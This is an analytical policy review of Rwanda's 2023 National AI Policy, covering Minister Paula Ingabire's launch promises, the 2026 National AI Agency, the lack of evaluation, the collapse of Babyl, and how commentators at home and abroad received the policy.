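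On 8 June 2026, Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. According to iAfrica, the agency takes over the responsibilities of the AI office inside MINICT. That would make it the successor to the office the policy proposed, but as a separate institution with a wider remit.

Minister Paula Ingabire explained the decision in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She said Rwanda had become one of Africa's leaders in AI readiness, but "readiness is not the same as delivery". AI work was spread across several institutions, she said, with none "holding a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale".

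This is a fairly frank assessment of the 2023 arrangements, since the Responsible AI Office's main purpose was coordination. Ingabire did not mention the office in the published remarks. It may never have received the mandate the policy recommended, or it may have had the mandate but been unable, as one unit in one ministry, to make other institutions follow the plan. The minister was making the case for a new agency, which gave her a reason to stress what was missing.

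Ingabire listed five problems for the agency to address: slow implementation, limited access to data suitable for AI, insufficient computing infrastructure, a shortage of the right talent, and too little investment. Data, computing and skills were the policy's three enablers in 2023. Ingabire still considered them obstacles in June 2026, although the government may have made progress on all three while demand grew faster.

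Ingabire said the agency would not replace C4IR Rwanda. The centre would continue working on policy, coordination and regulatory experiments, while the agency would focus on infrastructure, talent, commercialisation and putting AI systems into use. That division does not match the 2023 plan, which gave the centre many practical tasks, such as organising the five national AI projects with MINICT. Ingabire did not say which of these tasks would move to the agency.

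When Nkurunziza wrote about the agency that month, the government had not published the agency's structure or timetable. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency on 27 October. Olivier Twagirayezu became chief operations officer. He had directed the AI Scaling Hub, the best-funded part of the government's AI work, since 2025. Jessica Ingabire, a former analyst in the Office of the President, became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships. The announcement did not include a chief executive.

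The agency's power over companies and other public bodies is still uncertain. Its remit includes AI ethics and safety, but Moses Mugisha argued in the November 2026 opinion piece on allAfrica that its mandate appears to favour promotion over enforcement. He wrote that it can bring organisations together and guide strategy, but that its authority to make them comply is "less clear". Mugisha wants a dedicated AI law to give it that authority and to require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to assess risks continuously. Without such a law, the agency could have more staff and a higher profile than the old AI office but much the same difficulty getting others to act.

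### The state of evaluation

The government had not evaluated the policy by December 2025, according to the OECD's updated database entry. The entry lists a planned evaluation by a public body and assigns monitoring to the Responsible AI Office. The office was also supposed to drive implementation, so it would have been partly judging its own work. If the new agency inherits both roles, it will have the same conflict of interest.

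In its April 2026 assessment of Rwanda's potential in AI, UNDP praises the country's connectivity, data governance and institutions, and treats the 2023 policy as a sign of national ambition. The assessment covers potential rather than delivery, so it does not show how many of the 75 activities the responsible institutions have completed.

The government reported some progress in its statement to the International Labour Conference. It said that public servants received AI training at the end of 2025, and that employers' and workers' organisations received similar training in May 2026. It also said AI had shortened response times in health care. The statement gives no figures for any of this, although the number of civil servants trained is one of the plan's indicators. The plan is now in the fourth of its five fiscal years.

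## How Paula Ingabire presented the policy and how it was received

### The launch

Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's Minister of ICT and Innovation, had launched the National AI Policy by the end of June 2023, about two months after Cabinet approved it. A few days after the approval, President Paul Kagame urged African leaders at the Transform Africa Summit in Zimbabwe to "move quickly to embrace AI", according to the Embassy of Rwanda in Zimbabwe's *Make Artificial Intelligence work for Africa*. He acknowledged that AI's effects on jobs and safety were still unclear, but thought Africa had "the most to gain".

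The launch is hard to reconstruct. allAfrica carried a newspaper report of it around 29 June, but the report didn't give the day, the venue or the name of any speaker except Ingabire. CIO Africa quoted her from "a statement", so the ministry probably issued a written text. The newspaper's quotations sound more like speech, so there may also have been an event.

The policy may have been launched in the week of 12 June, when 21 policymakers from six countries met in Kigali and compared their work on AI policy. More than 270 people were also in the city for AfricAI, a conference on responsible AI. BMZ Digital.Global's *A collective voice for responsible and open AI*, an account of both meetings, quotes Yves Iradukunda, the ministry's permanent secretary at the time, but does not mention a launch.

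The first coverage added little to the government's own account. Much of the newspaper report matches the policy's published summary almost word for word, including a sentence in which "we" means the government. Neither that report nor CIO Africa's quotes anyone but the minister.

### Ingabire's claims and conditions

Ingabire's main claim was that Rwanda was positioning itself as Africa's leading place to test, develop and deploy trustworthy AI suited to the continent. She said this would bring economic growth, better public services and inclusive development.

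Ingabire said companies would also have to deploy AI, and that for this Rwanda needed "agile regulations", enough skilled people, funding, research and development, accurate data and "world class" computing infrastructure. Agile regulations are generally rules that a government can revise quickly as a technology changes. In the published remarks, she did not name any rule she wanted to introduce or change.

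Three years later, when she made the case for a national AI agency, Ingabire still counted data, computing, talent and investment among the problems.

### The two promises

Ingabire said the government would "walk the talk" by using AI itself, and gave two examples. Farmers would get early warnings based on more accurate weather predictions, which would improve food security. In Kigali, AI would optimise bus routes and timetables, saving fuel and passengers' time.

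The launch reports do not give a deadline, a budget or a responsible institution for either project. The policy's implementation plan has no activity for weather warnings or buses. The closest match is its programme of five national AI projects, which a task force had yet to choose.

AI weather warnings for farmers were still at the planning stage in early 2025. In October 2023, Ingabire had cited weather forecasting as an example of what AI could do for farmers, according to The New Times. At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, she called early warnings "one of the applications we're looking at" (The New Times, *Paris*, 2025). The system would also use satellite images and soil data, and would have to communicate in a language farmers understood.

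Ingabire said that start-ups working with the government had raised the accuracy of a Kinyarwanda language model from about 16% to about 86% in eight months, although the newspaper did not explain what the test measured. The obstacles in farming are harder to remove. The OECD case study on African AI governance found that much of the data for farming tools is fragmented or not digitised, and that smallholders often cannot pay for AI advice. Farmers are also more likely to use advice from people they already trust, such as extension workers.

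In June 2026, the ministry's new permanent secretary, Eraste Rurangwa, told a forum of political parties that Rwanda was already using AI in agriculture, healthcare and education, according to Umunota (2026). Rurangwa named no farming system in the reported remarks, but may have meant weather warnings. Rurangwa also repeated the $589 million estimate, now as a projection for 2030.

There is even less information about the buses. Ingabire's other examples in October 2023 were health insurance claims, tax collection and tools for community health workers. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) lists the AI Scaling Hub's three sectors, and transport is not among them. Rurangwa did not mention it either. Kigali may have improved its bus timetables in some other way, but AI for buses seems to have become a lower priority for the government, if work on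 it ever began.

### The minister's sectors

At the launch, Ingabire said the policy focused on the sectors with the highest economic impact, and listed six. Only three of these clearly match the five flagship sectors from the consultation. She did not list transport, although one of her two promises was about buses.

| Sector | Consultation | Launch, 2023 | Ingabire in Paris, 2025 | AI Scaling Hub |
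|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Transport | Yes | No | No | No |
| E-commerce and trade | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public administration | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manufacturing | No | Yes | No | No |

The four lists had different purposes, and the one from Paris may have been just examples. But only agriculture and health appear on all four, so a company reading the policy in 2023 could not have relied on its five sectors to predict where the government would concentrate.

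The first two lists may differ because of the economic research behind the policy. The New Times attributed the $589 million estimate to a study by McKinsey and the ministry. If this was the research that C4IR Rwanda did with McKinsey, Ingabire may have named the six sectors with the largest estimated gains, while the consultation's five may also have reflected what participants wanted. This is an inference, since neither Ingabire nor the centre has explained the change.

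### The claim that 70 per cent of the policy is about skills

Ingabire said that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills" in a podcast with Sanny Ntayombya of The New Times, no later than October 2023, according to the newspaper's *AI has potential to create jobs with higher economic value*. Nkurunziza wrongly reported in 2026 that she had said it at the launch. Neither launch report includes the remark.

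In the podcast, Ingabire discussed whether AI would destroy jobs. She thought it more useful to ask which tasks within a job would disappear, and said schools and universities would have to prepare people for that. She said the emphasis on skills was "very intentional" because without them Rwanda "would never be able to support the industry and its associated changes".

The published policy does not support the figure. Skills account for four of its 14 recommendations and 28% of its activities. Counting ten other activities that involve training, workshops or studies of skills gaps raises the share of activities to about 41%. Ingabire might have meant the share of the budget, which the published summary leaves out, but she was more likely speaking loosely. In Paris she said talent made up "maybe 60 per cent" of the focus.

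Moses Mugisha nevertheless used the number in the November 2026 opinion piece on allAfrica. He wrote that the policy devoted "roughly 70 per cent of its substantive content" to skills, and argued from this that the government had deliberately put understanding AI ahead of writing rules for it. The percentage is poor evidence for that argument, but the argument could still be right, since Crystal Rugege of C4IR Rwanda gave a similar reason for choosing a policy over a law.

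### Whether it was Africa's first AI policy

Access Partnership wrongly called Rwanda the first African country to design such a policy. This was easy to check at the time, because CIO Africa's launch report named Mauritius and Egypt as countries with national AI strategies, which date from 2018 and 2020. The OECD lists both Tunisia's and Rwanda's strategies under 2022, but Rwanda's Cabinet did not approve the policy until April 2023, which makes Rwanda fourth at best.

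The people working on Rwanda's document called it both a "policy" and a "strategy" in 2020, so the claim that it was first can't be defended by classing other countries' documents as strategies. It may have been the first on the sub-Saharan mainland, but the OECD dates the strategies of Ghana, Benin and Senegal to 2023 without giving months, so one of them may have come before the Rwandan Cabinet's decision that April. In her published launch remarks, Ingabire said Rwanda wanted to lead the continent in AI, but she did not say it had been the first to adopt a policy.

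### The rise and fall of Babyl

In May 2023, between the approval and the launch, C4IR Rwanda's acting managing director, Joris Cyizere, cited the digital health service Babyl as an example of what AI could do for Rwanda. Babyl had more than 2.6 million registered patients and carried out up to 4,000 consultations a day, The New Times reported. Its new AI tool helped call-centre nurses decide how urgently a patient needed care and from whom. The tool suggested questions, recorded the symptoms and helped the nurse choose the next step. If the patient needed an appointment, the doctor received the same information.

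Babyl's British parent company, Babylon, was by then in serious financial trouble. It had lost $221.4 million in 2022, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). On 7 August, Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met Babyl's managing director, Shivon Byamukama, to prepare for Babylon's bankruptcy. Later that month Babyl, which employed more than 600 people in Rwanda, was still seeing patients six days a week, and Byamukama said it was talking to potential investors.

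Babyl was not rescued in time. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* quotes a company email telling staff that it would begin "winding down Babyl Rwanda" while looking for a new owner. In September 2023, about four months after Cyizere's interview and less than three months after the policy's launch, The New Times cited reports that Babyl had stopped operating in Rwanda.

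These reports attribute the closure to Babylon's finances and the collapse of a planned merger, so it is not evidence that AI triage had failed. But the closure does expose a weakness in Rwanda's plan to attract companies that want to test new products. Millions of people had registered with a service that depended on a company abroad. None of the policy's 75 activities directly addresses how to keep a public service running if its supplier fails, although the planned procurement guidelines could cover this.

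*Artificial Intelligence Background*, a page on the website of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, still lists a healthcare chatbot pilot with Babylon and Babyl among its "key ongoing projects". The page is probably out of date, since the same list includes "co-designing" the AI policy that Cabinet approved in 2023.

### Reception at home and abroad

Cyizere presented the policy on 3 August at the Rwanda Internet Governance Forum (2023) in Kigali, where it was well received. The forum drew 230 participants from government, business, universities and civil society. Ingabire also spoke, but the forum's summary of her speech covers affordable internet access, digital skills and data. In a recorded message, Ozonnia Ojielo, the United Nations' resident coordinator in Rwanda, called the AI policy and the data protection law two "profound achievements".

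The forum's report records no objections to the policy. It includes a resolution to raise public awareness of AI and the policy's benefits, which suggests that participants thought few people knew about either.

Officials from Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, India and Uganda had a chance to learn from Rwanda's experience at the June policymakers' meeting in Kigali. Senegal did not attend, although Niyel, a Senegalese organisation, helped organise the AfricAI conference. A Senegalese study visit to Rwanda that year is unconfirmed. Senegal published its own strategy in 2023, according to the OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), so Rwanda's policy would have had little time to influence it.

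Outside commentators have read the policy quite differently. In University College Dublin's *AI policies in Africa* (2025), the researcher Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye compared it with Ghana's strategy, calling Rwanda's attitude to global technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative". In this account, Rwanda ties control of data to national security because of its history of identity-based violence, and uses AI for immediate problems such as rural healthcare and food security, while Ghana wants foreign investment and broad modernisation.

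By contrast, *Nigeria vs Rwanda* (2024), a guest post on ICTworks, described Rwanda as "growth-oriented" and seeking to attract investors, and Nigeria as more concerned with regulation and ethics. It suggested that other African governments should combine the two approaches.

The second reading fits the published policy better, though the two conflict less than they seem to because they compare Rwanda with different countries. Rwanda's data protection law restricts storing personal data abroad, which supports part of Kwarkye's case. But under the policy, Rwanda invites foreign cloud providers, researchers and investors, and seeks to become a computing hub for the continent. Kwarkye presents that kind of regional ambition as more typical of Ghana.

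### The worry that AI policies may be symbolic

Julius Bizimungu, business editor of The New Times, raised a more basic doubt in 2025. He asked Bilel Jamoussi of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, whether AI policies might become "symbolic rather than transformative". Jamoussi replied that governments could prevent this by involving business, universities and civil society, adapting the rules to local conditions, and building institutions able to carry them out. He added that governments would need clear objectives, timelines and indicators, and regular checks on progress.

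Jamoussi was talking about Africa in general. By those criteria, Rwanda's policy does well on paper, with a five-year timetable and an indicator for every planned result. It does much worse on checking progress, because the published indicators have no targets and the government had not evaluated the policy by December 2025.

Similar doubts appeared in Rwanda when Cabinet approved the AI agency. allAfrica's *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), an editorial from The New Times, welcomed the decision and credited the 2023 policy with helping lay the groundwork. But it argued that policies matter only when they produce results. Ingabire answered that the agency would take on a "dedicated implementation role".

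The commentator Carl Mabuka gave a more concrete reason for concern in allAfrica that month. Mabuka needed someone to adapt a partly trained language model to natural Kinyarwanda, and could list only two people in Kigali able to do it, both booked for the rest of the year. This suggests that such people were still scarce three years into a policy that put skills first. However, it is one person's experience with a very specialised job, and the start-ups Ingabire praised in Paris had evidently found people to do similar work.
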